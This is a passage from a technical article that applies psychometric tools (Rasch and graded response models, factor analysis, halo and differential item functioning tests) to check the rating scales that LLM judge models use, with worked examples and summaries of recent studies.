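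Bradley and Massof attribute disordered thresholds to the model instead. They argue that a rating scale is by definition a line divided into ordered bands, so a model of one should never produce disordered thresholds. When they simulated ratings from ordered bands, Andrich's model still produced disordered thresholds, and with more categories its estimates became negatively correlated with the true values. This can happen, for example, when a judge follows the graded response model with three categories and a discrimination of 1. If the judge's cumulative thresholds are less than 1.39 apart, the middle rating is never the most likely, and a partial credit model fitted to the ratings would tend to have reversed thresholds.

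The disagreement depends on whether the thresholds describe separate judgements. A judge model produces one probability for each rating token, so nobody observes those judgements, and the same probabilities could arise in other ways. Adams and colleagues are therefore right that reversed thresholds do not prove that the categories are out of order. But their conclusion assumes that the ratings fit the partial credit model, in which the categories are always in order. Andrich reasonably asks for independent evidence of that order, although average quality in each category is more direct evidence than the thresholds.

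Developers can keep using expected scores to rank responses if Adams and colleagues are right, and need only worry about the spacing between scores. If Andrich is right, they should revise the scale before averaging any ratings, because a 2 has not been shown to represent a level of quality between 1 and 3.

### Nine language models rating hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (August 2026) tested threshold order in language models' ratings. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments that human annotators had already rated. Nine questions had five options, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the tenth had three. The models answered all ten questions about a comment in a single reply, with one letter for each. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to these letters,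 so the results describe sampled ratings and not token probabilities.

The table shows the result for each five-option question and how many options the researchers kept when they fitted the model to human ratings. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among the nine models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Question | Order of the models' thresholds | Options kept for human ratings | Agreement among models |
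|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | In order | 5 | 0.860 |
| Respect | In order | 5 | 0.874 |
| Humiliate | In order | 3 | 0.820 |
| Attack or defend | In order | 4 | 0.759 |
| Insult | One reversal | 4 | 0.842 |
| Status | One reversal | 2 | 0.734 |
| Dehumanize | No overall order | 2 | 0.723 |
| Violence | No overall order | 2 | 0.758 |
| Genocide | No overall order | 2 | 0.547 |

Agreement between models is a poor guide to whether thresholds are ordered. The models agreed almost equally well on whether a comment attacks a group (0.759) and whether it calls for violence (0.758), but only the first question had ordered thresholds. The agreement figures come from a smaller set of 70 comments, so the comparison is not exact. Still, models can agree closely when thresholds are disordered. If all nine models answer "strongly disagree" for most comments when asked whether they call for violence,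 and "strongly agree" for the rest, they agree almost perfectly but rarely use the middle options.

This may be why the severe questions did worst. Whether a comment calls for killing a large group of people is close to a yes-or-no question, so few comments fit "neither disagree nor agree". Categories also had to be merged in the human ratings of these questions, so the problem may be more with the questions than with the models. The study does not report how hateful the comments in each category were on average, which would show whether the middle options were out of order or only rare.

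The researchers used the merged options to compare the models' scale of hatefulness with the human one, so the strong rank correlation between the two scales is not evidence that the original five options worked. The question about dehumanization also ranked higher on the models' scale than on the human one, and the question about hate speech ranked lower. The researchers suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do. About 88% of both people and models judged one comment about disabled people to be violent, but only 11% of models also judged it genocidal, compared with 75% of people.

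### Checking a judge's token probabilities

Token probabilities make the threshold test easier, because a single response is enough to estimate the gap between two thresholds. In the partial credit model, taking the log-odds for two neighbouring ratings and subtracting those for the next pair up removes θ:

log(P_k² / (P_{k−1} · P_{k+1})) = τ_{k+1} − τ_k

A negative gap means the two thresholds around rating k are reversed. For response A, the gaps around ratings 2, 3 and 4 are 0.06, 0.92 and 1.50, so all four thresholds are in order. If the model holds, every response the judge rates with the same prompt should give the same gaps. Response B's gaps are roughly similar, at 0.52 around 3 and 1.70 around 4. Response C has no probability on the middle ratings, so its gaps are undefined. Adding 0.01 to each probability makes the gaps around 2 and 4 strongly negative, but their size then depends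 mostly on the added constant.

Developers should calculate the gaps for each response before averaging them. Suppose one response gets probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 on a three-point scale, and another gets 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80. Each has a gap of 0.71, so the categories are in the intended order. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41, and the gap becomes −1.65 only because a bad response has been mixed with a good one. A single response can also produce negative gaps if the judge is uncertain about a fact, like the drug dose that deserves either a 1 or a 5. If the gaps are negative for that response but positive for others, this suggests a problem with the response rather than the scale.

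A judge's bias towards certain numbers can also reverse thresholds. If this bias halved the probability of "3" relative to the other ratings, the gap around 3 for response A would fall by 2·log 2, from 0.92 to −0.47. Better responses would still shift probability towards higher ratings, so this would clearly be the kind of case Adams and colleagues describe.

For these reasons, developers should also check the average quality in each category. They need to estimate θ from another source, such as other judges or human comparisons, because an estimate from the same ratings would partly depend on the order being checked. The average for category k is Σ p_k·θ / Σ p_k over all responses, so the check includes even ratings that are never the most likely. If this average falls from one category to the next higher one by more than sampling error, the labels are in the wrong order for those responses.

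*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) uses a longer checklist. Each category must have at least ten ratings and a fit statistic below 1.30, the averages must rise, and the thresholds must be in order. The mislabelled lowest level in Linacre's example had a fit statistic of 1.47, so it would have failed the fit requirement as well as the one on averages.

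Their own results show why ordered thresholds are not enough. They had a language model answer 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 invented Koreans. On the questions about mobile devices, it chose the lowest of four options in 0.3% of answers, compared with 13.7% for real people. The thresholds were still in the right order, at −14.7, 3.8 and 10.9. Thresholds tend to reverse around a rare middle category, but a rare lowest category just makes the first threshold very low. A judge model that almost never gives a 1 could therefore pass the threshold test.

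### Merging categories

The usual remedy for a category that does not work is to merge it with a neighbour, which psychometricians call collapsing. Winsteps recommends starting with categories whose averages are out of order and then merging the rarely used ones, but only if the narrow categories are a problem for the user. With token probabilities, developers only have to add the two categories' probabilities. Asking the judge to use a shorter scale is a different change, because the judge may divide its probability differently when given fewer options.

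Merging rating categories can put thresholds in order without making the model fit better. In *Diagnosing depression in primary care*, all ten questions of a depression questionnaire had disordered thresholds. The researchers merged "slightly less than half of the time" with "slightly more than half of the time", which put every threshold in order but did not significantly improve the fit. Bradley and Massof call this kind of merging data manipulation because analysts repeat it until the thresholds match their expectations.

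Quan and Wang (2025), in *Collapsing or Not?*, show that the effect of merging categories depends on the model. In the graded response model, merging two categories removes the cumulative threshold between them and leaves the others unchanged. But ratings that followed a partial credit model no longer do so after merging. The model requires the log-odds of a 3 to rise at a constant rate with θ. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, merging ratings 1 and 2 makes the log-odds rise by close to 2 per unit of θ for very poor responses and close to 1 for very good ones. In their simulations, merging a category with 5% or less of the ratings biased the thresholds of the generalized partial credit model but had little effect on its estimates of θ. The misfit was detectable only in the larger samples, so a small test might not reveal it.

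Merging categories affects an expected score more, because it changes the values of the ratings. Responses A and C tie at 3.63 on the original scale. If developers merge 2 with 3 and renumber the four remaining categories, C scores 2.97 and A scores 2.73. If they merge 3 with 4 instead, A scores 3.03 and C scores 2.97. Developers with no independent reason to prefer one merger can keep the original categories and check whether a ranking stays the same under both mergers.

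A category can also be rare because of the dataset. Song and Hong found that anyone relying on the language model's answers would have merged the two lowest options. Merging them in the human answers about computers would have put 25.8% of people at the bottom of the scale and cut separation, which compares the real spread of people's skills with the measurement error, from 3.31 to 2.26. Similarly, a judge may hardly use its lowest ratings on a set of good responses but need them for a worse set.

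### The risk of finer scales

More rating categories allow finer distinctions, but they also give raters more chances to make mistakes. *Rasch validation of the short form (8 item) PC-QoL questionnaire* examined eight questions that parents answer, each with seven categories, and found disordered thresholds in all eight. The researchers tried six and then five categories before settling on four.

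*PersistBench* (2026) compared rating scales of five to ten points, using three judge models and 30 samples. All three judges gave the same rating to 40% of samples on the five-point scale and 13.3% on the ten-point scale. Some of that drop is inevitable, since three judges rating at random would agree 4% of the time with five categories and 1% with ten. A measure of disagreement that adjusts for scale length rose only from 0.073 to 0.088. With so few samples, this is weak evidence that the judges disagree more on the longer scale.

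Other results do not show a steady decline as scales get finer. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six judge models and 12 people rated 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models and people agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, with 0–100 in between. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the comparison concerns the range of numbers more than the number of categories. If a judge model only stretched one internal score to fit each range, its scores on the three scales would agree almost perfectly. The models' scores agreed closely across scales for sentence similarity and toxicity, but much less for chat responses and summaries.

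The choice of numbers on a rating scale may matter more than how many there are. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on sentiment and toxicity. After scores were converted to a seven-point scale, 37% of the designs that used −3 to 3 differed from human ratings by more than 0.2 points on average, compared with 10% of those that used 0 to 100 and 7% of those that used 0 to 1.

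None of these three studies tested the order of thresholds. On a 100-point scale, reversals are almost certain if a judge puts more probability on round numbers. Suppose it puts 30% on 80 and 2% each on 79, 81 and 82. The gap around 81 is then −2.7, which is a reversal. This does little harm to the expected score, because 80 and 81 have nearly the same value. Checking whether average quality rises from each number to the next is a larger problem. Even ten ratings per category would require 1,000 ratings spread evenly over the scale, and many more if the judge favors round numbers.

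## Whether one quality explains the ratings

Even if the rating categories are in the right order, a judge model could rank responses by a blend of accuracy, tone and length. The item response models described so far assume that each response has a single latent quality, θ, on each scale. Psychometricians check this assumption by looking for patterns in the ratings that θ doesn't explain.

### Unidimensionality and local independence

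Suppose a judge model rates responses on accuracy, completeness and style. The three ratings will usually be correlated, because better responses tend to do better on all three. If one quality produces the whole correlation, it should disappear among responses with the same θ. Learning that one of these responses got a 5 for accuracy would then be no help in predicting its style rating. This property is local independence:

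P(x₁, x₂, …, x_n | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ) · … · P(x_n | θ)

Here x₁ to x_n are the ratings of one response on n questions. The ratings are unidimensional if one number per response is enough to make this equation true. If it takes two numbers, such as one for content and one for style, the ratings are two-dimensional.

Judge models can violate local independence for a reason unrelated to quality. When a model writes several ratings in one reply, each rating becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. A 5 for accuracy can then directly raise the probability of a 5 for style, so the expected score for style depends on which accuracy rating the model happened to write.

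### Four tests for a second quality

Factor analysis starts from a table of ratings with a row for each response and a column for each question. Ordinary correlations between the columns treat the categories as equally spaced, and they come out too low when there are few categories. Polychoric correlations avoid both problems by assuming that each rating comes from a normally distributed impression cut into bands, much as in the graded response model, and estimating the correlation between those impressions. For example, suppose two questions each have two categories, with half of the responses in each category. If 40% of responses get the higher rating on both questions and 40% get the lower rating on both, the ordinary correlation is 0.60 but the polychoric correlation is 0.81.

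The analysis produces a loading for each question and a set of eigenvalues. When there is only one factor, a question's loading is its correlation with that factor. The eigenvalues show how much of the variation each dimension accounts for. If four questions all correlate at 0.6, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which fits a single factor. If the questions form two pairs that correlate at 0.8 within each pair and 0.4 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2. The largest eigenvalue is similar in both cases, so developers have to look at the second one as well.

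The number of factors is partly a matter of judgement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) analysed how 25 language models rated 240 statements about their own behaviour. A standard rule, which keeps any factor stronger than random data would produce, gave 19 small factors that Contreras attributes to the method. Contreras instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution.

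Principal components analysis of residuals starts from a fitted Rasch model. The model gives an expected rating for each response on each question, and the residual is the actual rating minus the expected one, divided by its standard deviation. The analysis then finds groups of questions whose residuals rise and fall together. If accuracy and sourcing have positive weights on a component while style and tone have negative ones, some responses have better content and worse writing than θ predicts. Rasch analysts often investigate when the largest eigenvalue is above 2, because a component with an eigenvalue of 2 accounts for as much residual variance as two questions.

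A simpler test correlates the residuals of two questions at a time. A high correlation can mean that the questions share something besides θ, such as nearly the same wording. However, when the same few ratings also determine θ, these correlations average about −1/(n − 1) for n questions, or −0.25 for five, so a correlation of zero may already indicate some dependence.

Bifactor models estimate how much a second quality matters. Every question loads on a general factor, and each group of related questions also loads on a factor of its own. Suppose six questions load 0.7 on the general factor, and each of two groups of three loads 0.4 on its group factor. The variance of the total score has three parts:

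- the general factor contributes (6 × 0.7)² = 17.64
- the two group factors contribute 2 × (3 × 0.4)² = 2.88
- the questions' separate errors contribute 6 × (1 − 0.49 − 0.16) = 2.10

The general factor therefore accounts for 78% of the variance, and all the factors together account for 91%. In this case, a developer could reasonably use the total to measure the general factor, even though the ratings are not strictly unidimensional.

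### One curve through the rating probabilities

These four tests need ratings on several questions, but developers can use token probabilities to run a partial test with only one question. The K probabilities of a response sum to one, so they define a point in a simplex. For a three-point scale, the simplex is a triangle whose corners represent certainty in a rating of 1, 2 or 3. For a five-point scale, it has four dimensions.

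If one latent quality θ determines the probabilities and the thresholds are fixed, each value of θ corresponds to one point. As θ increases, the point moves along a curve from the corner for the lowest rating to the corner for the highest. Every response should be on this curve, however much responses differ in other ways.

The expected score rises along the curve, so two responses with the same expected score should have the same probability for every rating. Responses A and C have the same expected score but different rating probabilities. Developers could sort real responses by expected score and compare the rating distributions of responses with similar scores, without choosing a particular item response model.

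They can also test a specific model. In the partial credit model, raising θ by one unit adds one to the log-odds of every pair of neighbouring ratings, so the curve is a straight line when plotted in these log-odds. A principal components analysis of them should give one dominant component with equal weights for all the pairs. For the graded response model, the same is true of the log-odds of getting each rating or higher.

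A response can be off the curve even if there is only one quality. Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds of −1 and 1, and the judge model gives equal probability to a response being at θ = −2 or θ = 2. The rating probabilities would be the average of two points on the curve, about 0.365, 0.27 and 0.365. A response at θ = 0 has the same expected score of 2, but its probabilities are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Averaging probabilities over several prompts can have the same effect, and so can using stricter thresholds for essays than for mathematics. Points far from the curve are therefore evidence against one quality with fixed thresholds, but they don't show which part of that assumption is wrong.

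### Why a single question can hide two qualities

Passing the test is even less conclusive, because a judge model that always combines two qualities in the same proportions will produce a perfect curve. The table shows two invented responses. Accuracy and style have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the first question, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second.

| Response | Accuracy | Style | θ on the first question | θ on the second question |
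|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

On the first question, D and F have the same θ and therefore the same probability for every rating. No analysis of that question's ratings could show that D is accurate but badly written while F is inaccurate but well written. Collecting more responses or repeating the prompt wouldn't help. The second question separates D from F because it weights the two qualities differently from the first. Another prompt or judge model with different weights could do the same.

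Two unrelated qualities can produce a strong first factor, and so look like one quality, if every question combines them. For example, if accuracy and style are unrelated and vary equally, the values of θ on these two questions correlate at 0.84, and one component accounts for 92% of their variation.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one salient feature, influences ratings that should be separate. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on different traits were implausibly similar. A halo effect produces a strong single factor, but so does a real general quality. For example, someone who knows a subject well often explains it accurately, completely and clearly.

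*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found a very strong factor in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judge models compared each response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The prompt told them not to mix the criteria. Averaged over the judges, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The paper calls this factor collapse and concludes that judges can't meaningfully separate the criteria on this benchmark.

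Some of the correlation probably reflects real differences in quality. The responses came from models ranging from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022. A model that writes incoherent text does badly on almost any criterion. The prompt also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both. Because the judges gave all their ratings in one reply, earlier ratings could influence later ones. When the researchers had judges rate criteria separately, the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

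The overall verdicts were much less orderly. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict them from the five criteria, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. This left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and 52–61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained with written reasoning and 87–90% without. They interpret the unexplained variation as judges departing from their own rubric. However, the judges were instructed to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task. A judge that followed this instruction could weight correctness heavily for a proof and style heavily for a poem, and one equation for all tasks would then fit poorly.

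Converting the verdicts into Elo ratings, which give each model one number based on its wins and losses, removed almost all of this disorder. The criteria then explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall ratings. Ratings of whole models can therefore look one-dimensional even when verdicts on single responses do not. Policy optimization rewards single responses, so developers should test dimensionality on responses too.

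Language models may also merge distinct scales in tasks other than judging. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had language models answer survey questions as invented people and found that scales that were distinct in human answers merged into a single direction.

### Measuring halo in essay scores

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real ability by analysing residuals. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on its five official competencies. Each judge scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli registered hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

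Raw correlations between the competencies were high, at 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and 0.64 for the human scores, but students who are good at one part of writing are often good at others. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a many-facet Rasch model and measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on the five competencies. These correlations are positive if a judge who scores an essay higher than the Rasch model predicts on grammar also tends to do so on argument and the other competencies. Halo averaged 0.264 across the judges, and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

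The planned comparison used trained human raters of English essays from another collection, ASAP. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges exceeded this by 0.116, just over the margin of 0.10 in the registered plan. But the judges and humans had scored different essays with different rubrics. When Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, the result reversed:

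| | ASAP set 7 | ASAP set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Judge models, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan. The human results also depend heavily on the calibration. The same raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the judges.

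A likely reason is that the Rasch model estimates each essay's θ from everyone who rated it. In the joint analysis, 11 of the 13 raters were judge models, so θ mostly represented their shared view. If the human raters liked an essay more than the judges did, their residuals would be positive on every trait and look like halo. But a bias shared by all the judges, such as overrating essays with sophisticated vocabulary, would become part of θ and not appear in their residuals. The second comparison therefore favours the judges, and this measure can only detect halo that differs between raters.

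An experiment with six of the cheaper judges gives clearer evidence. Scoring each competency in a separate request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges. The essays were the same, so the writers' ability cannot explain the reduction. About half of the measured halo therefore seems to come from rating all the competencies in one request. The rest could be an overall impression that the judge forms again in each request, or a real strength of the essay that the judge values more than other judges do.

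### When judges share a factor that people do not

Several judge models can agree closely because they all detect quality or because they all make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement among judge models with agreement among people. Part of the study used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five judge models. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

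| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judges' shared factor with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |

If judges and people were rating one quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be the geometric mean of the first two columns. For linguistic acceptability, that is about 0.356, but the actual correlation is 0.207. Dividing 0.207 by 0.356 gives 0.58, an estimate of the correlation between what the judges share and what the people share. The predicted and actual correlations are much closer for task quality, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as the only criterion with verifiable requirements.

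Mukherjee and colleagues express the same problem as an angle. If each rater's scores form a vector centred on zero, the cosine of the angle between two vectors is their correlation, so 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. They compare each judge and a third person with the average of two other people's scores. For linguistic acceptability, the judges' average angle was 75.4° and the third person's was 64.4°.

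Averaging more judges reduces random error but doesn't remove what the judges have in common. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach 66.5° for linguistic acceptability (a correlation of 0.40) and 64.6° for hallucinations (0.43), compared with 64.4° (0.43) and 63.8° (0.44) for one person. These gaps are small, but an unlimited panel would have almost no random error and one person has plenty, so the panel should have done much better than the person if both were rating the same quality. For task quality, two judges were enough to beat one person.

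*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven datasets with ordered ratings. It compared three language models with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. In every dataset, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On ratings of assistant replies, for instance, their average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more, was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels. This was true whether the language models rated one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, so rating everything together can't be the only cause.

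The judges also often made the same mistakes. When the decision model Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a general difference in strictness could also produce higher agreement among judges. Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people on average on six of the seven datasets, but that difference alone would not imply a second quality.

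Residuals can suggest which criteria don't fit the common factor. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 judge models and eight people. Each model gave a summary one quality estimate, θ, across coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The θ estimates from the judges and from people correlated at 0.372. Residual hardness, the average size of the residuals for each summary and criterion, correlated at only 0.145 between the two groups. For factual consistency, residual hardness was above the group's median on 74.7% of summaries for the judges and 50.8% for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%.

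The researchers suggest that checking facts against a source is harder for judge models. Another possibility is that consistency is a separate quality in the judges' ratings. A fluent summary with an invented fact would get a θ between its high fluency rating and its low consistency rating, leaving a large residual on both. Residual hardness can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show whether the ratings were too high or too low, but correlations between the signed residuals could.

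### Length as a salient feature

Length, for example, could produce halo. Contreras also had 151 people and three judge models rate responses from the 25 models on five qualities, including verbosity. Across the 25 models, average word count correlated at 0.87 with the judges' verbosity ratings and at 0.44 with the human ratings.

Noise in the human averages exaggerates the difference. Their reliability was 0.31, so they could not have correlated with anything at much more than √0.31, or about 0.56. Correcting for this noise raises the human correlation from 0.44 to about 0.79.

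Comparing correlations within each group is more informative, since noise lowers all of a group's correlations by the same proportion. Contreras defined verbosity by unrequested additions, such as disclaimers and introductions, as well as by length. People's ratings correlated about equally with word count (0.44) and the number of disclaimers (0.41), while the judges' ratings correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than with disclaimers (0.48). The margins of error are wide with 25 models, but the judges seem to have relied more on length.

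Length does not seem to have affected everything the judges rated. Their ratings of responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, correlated at no more than 0.16 with length, formatting or exclamation marks. A different problem is that the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, even though the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other.

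Contreras used these three correlations to test for a single factor. If one factor produces all three sets of scores, with loadings a for self-descriptions, b for judges and c for people, the correlation between self-descriptions and people is ac. The product of the other two correlations is (ab)(bc), or acb². Since b² can't be more than 1, ac must be at least as large as this product, which is about 0.32. The observed correlation between self-descriptions and people is only 0.18, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.07. Because that interval includes zero, a single factor remains possible.

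### Why high internal consistency is not enough

Developers often summarize how well ratings hang together with an internal consistency coefficient, such as Cronbach's alpha. If the questions have equal variances and an average correlation of r, the coefficient for n questions is

α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Alpha can be high even when the questions measure two separate qualities. Suppose five questions about accuracy correlate at 0.8 with one another, five questions about style do the same, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.36, and alpha is 0.85, which many researchers would accept as good.

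Alpha also can't show whether a single factor is quality or a halo effect. If a response's confident tone leads a judge to raise all ten of its ratings, the correlations between questions rise, and so does alpha. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with a dataset whose correct verdicts are known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten claims and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. The internal consistency of its verdicts was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for the correct verdicts.

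Independent errors at the same rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470. The judge's errors tended to cluster within the same questions and answers, which raised it back to 0.522. The choice of answers had a much larger effect. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, making the answers more varied in quality raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

Feuer and colleagues found that correctness, completeness and style each had an alpha of about 0.90 or higher across the benchmark's requests, and that the criteria were nearly interchangeable. Both results could come from a judge that rated only confidence of tone on all three criteria, or from an accurate judge rating models that differ mainly in general ability.

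Agreement with human labels is better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that classifiers limited to the surface form of responses reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge could therefore match many human labels without assessing the quality those labels are supposed to measure.

To distinguish quality from a halo effect, developers can change one quality at a time. They could replace a correct date in a well-written response with a wrong one of the same length, then ask for accuracy and style ratings in separate requests. If the judge separates the two qualities, only the accuracy rating should fall. If the style rating falls too, the error has caused a halo effect. If neither rating falls, the judge has probably missed the error. Developers can also make the sentences clumsy without changing the facts, to test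 whether poor style lowers the accuracy rating.

A judge might pass both tests and still produce a single strong factor on ordinary responses, probably because accuracy and style usually occur together in those responses. They may stop occurring together once a policy trains on the score.

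## Whether equal quality gets equal scores across kinds of response

A judge model might measure a single quality and still give some kinds of response higher scores than equally good responses of other kinds. For example, it might give a long answer an expected score of 3.89 and an equally good short answer 3.60.

The property that rules this out is measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, distinguished several forms of it and applied them to the fairness of employment and admissions tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the basic condition, which for ratings is

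P(rating = k | θ, group) = P(rating = k | θ)

for every rating, quality and group. Once θ is known, the group gives no further help in predicting the rating. Psychometricians call a violation in a single question, or item, differential item functioning (DIF). They usually compare groups of people, such as men and women. For judge models, the groups can be kinds of response, and the items are the criteria that the judge rates.

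Meredith argued that bias in a test probably depends on latent variables that are irrelevant to its purpose. For example, if a confident tone raised a judge's scores, the kinds of response that tend to sound confident would score higher than others of equal quality.

### Differences in quality and differences in scoring

Long answers may score higher on average because they are better, so a higher average does not establish DIF. Researchers call a real difference between groups "impact", and separating it from DIF requires comparing the groups at equal quality (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*). Equal averages don't rule out DIF either, since a judge could overrate long answers that are worse.

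In the invented example below, a judge's ratings follow a graded response model with a discrimination of 1 and cumulative thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The long answers are better on average, and the judge also overrates them. The last two columns show expected scores under two forms of bias.

| Quality θ | Share of short answers | Share of long answers | Score, short | Score, long (constant bias) | Score, long (growing bias) |
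|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 3.60 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 4.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 |

The constant bias adds 0.5 to the log-odds of getting any given rating or higher, which multiplies those odds by about 1.65 at every level of quality. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. The growing bias adds 0.5θ, which is 0 at θ = 0 and 1 at θ = 2. This is non-uniform DIF because the bias varies with quality.

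With the constant bias, the short answers average 3.30 and the long ones 4.14. If the short answers had the same mix of quality as the long ones, they would average 3.88. The difference in quality therefore accounts for 0.58 of the 0.84-point gap, and the judge's bias accounts for the other 0.26.

As with severity, a constant bias in the log-odds changes the expected score less near the top of the scale. In the table, the bias adds 0.30 points at θ = 0 and 0.23 at θ = 2. Developers could correct it exactly by subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds for every long answer.

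### Two tests for DIF

One common test uses ordinal logistic regression, which predicts a rating from the quality of a response and the group it belongs to.

1. Get an estimate of θ for each response.
2. Fit a model in which only quality matters: log-odds(rating ≥ k) = bθ − c_k.
3. Add a term dL, where L is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. If the fit improves, the judge rates equally good long and short answers differently.
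4. Add a term eθL. If the fit improves again, the size of the difference depends on quality.

In the example, the constant bias would give d = 0.5 and e = 0, and the growing bias would give d = 0 and e = 0.5.

With thousands of responses, even a trivial bias can be statistically significant, so researchers often require a minimum improvement in a measure of fit called pseudo-R². The threshold was 0.03 in *Measuring PROMIS pain interference in German patients with chronic conditions* and 0.035 in *Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample*. These cutoffs are conventions for questionnaires. For a judge model, the gap in expected score between kinds of response at each level of quality is easier to interpret, because developers can compare it with the usual gap between competing responses.

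The other test compares two item response models, one with equal parameters for both groups and one with separate parameters.

1. Fix the average quality of the short answers at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. Leave both free for the long answers, which may be better or more varied.
2. Choose some criteria as anchors, and give each of them the same discrimination and thresholds for long and short answers.
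3. Fit the model with equal parameters for the criterion being tested as well.
4. Fit it again, with separate parameters for that criterion in the two groups.
5. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Freeing a five-point criterion adds five parameters (one discrimination and four thresholds), so a result above 11.07 is significant at the 5% level.

The DIF is uniform if the thresholds for long answers are all lower by the same amount, and non-uniform if the discrimination differs for long answers. The thresholds can also shift by different amounts, for instance if only the threshold between 4 and 5 is lower for long answers.

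### The anchor problem

Both tests depend on where θ comes from. A developer might match long and short answers on the judge's own expected score. With the constant bias, a long answer at θ = 0.5 and a short one at θ = 1 both score 3.60, so the developer would treat them as equally good and find no bias, although the short answer is better.

Using several criteria does not help if the judge overrates long answers by the same amount on all of them. With a discrimination of 1, adding c to the quality of every long answer and subtracting c from the bias on every criterion leaves all the rating probabilities unchanged. The developer therefore cannot tell a biased judge from a fair judge reading better answers from the ratings alone, however many they collect. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls DIF detection "ill-posed" when the anchors are unknown and researchers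 make no further assumptions.

Wallin and Huang give an example in which five items have true biases of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher uses the last item as the anchor, the apparent biases become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the three fair items look biased and the most biased item looks fair. The group's average quality also appears 0.8 higher than it is.

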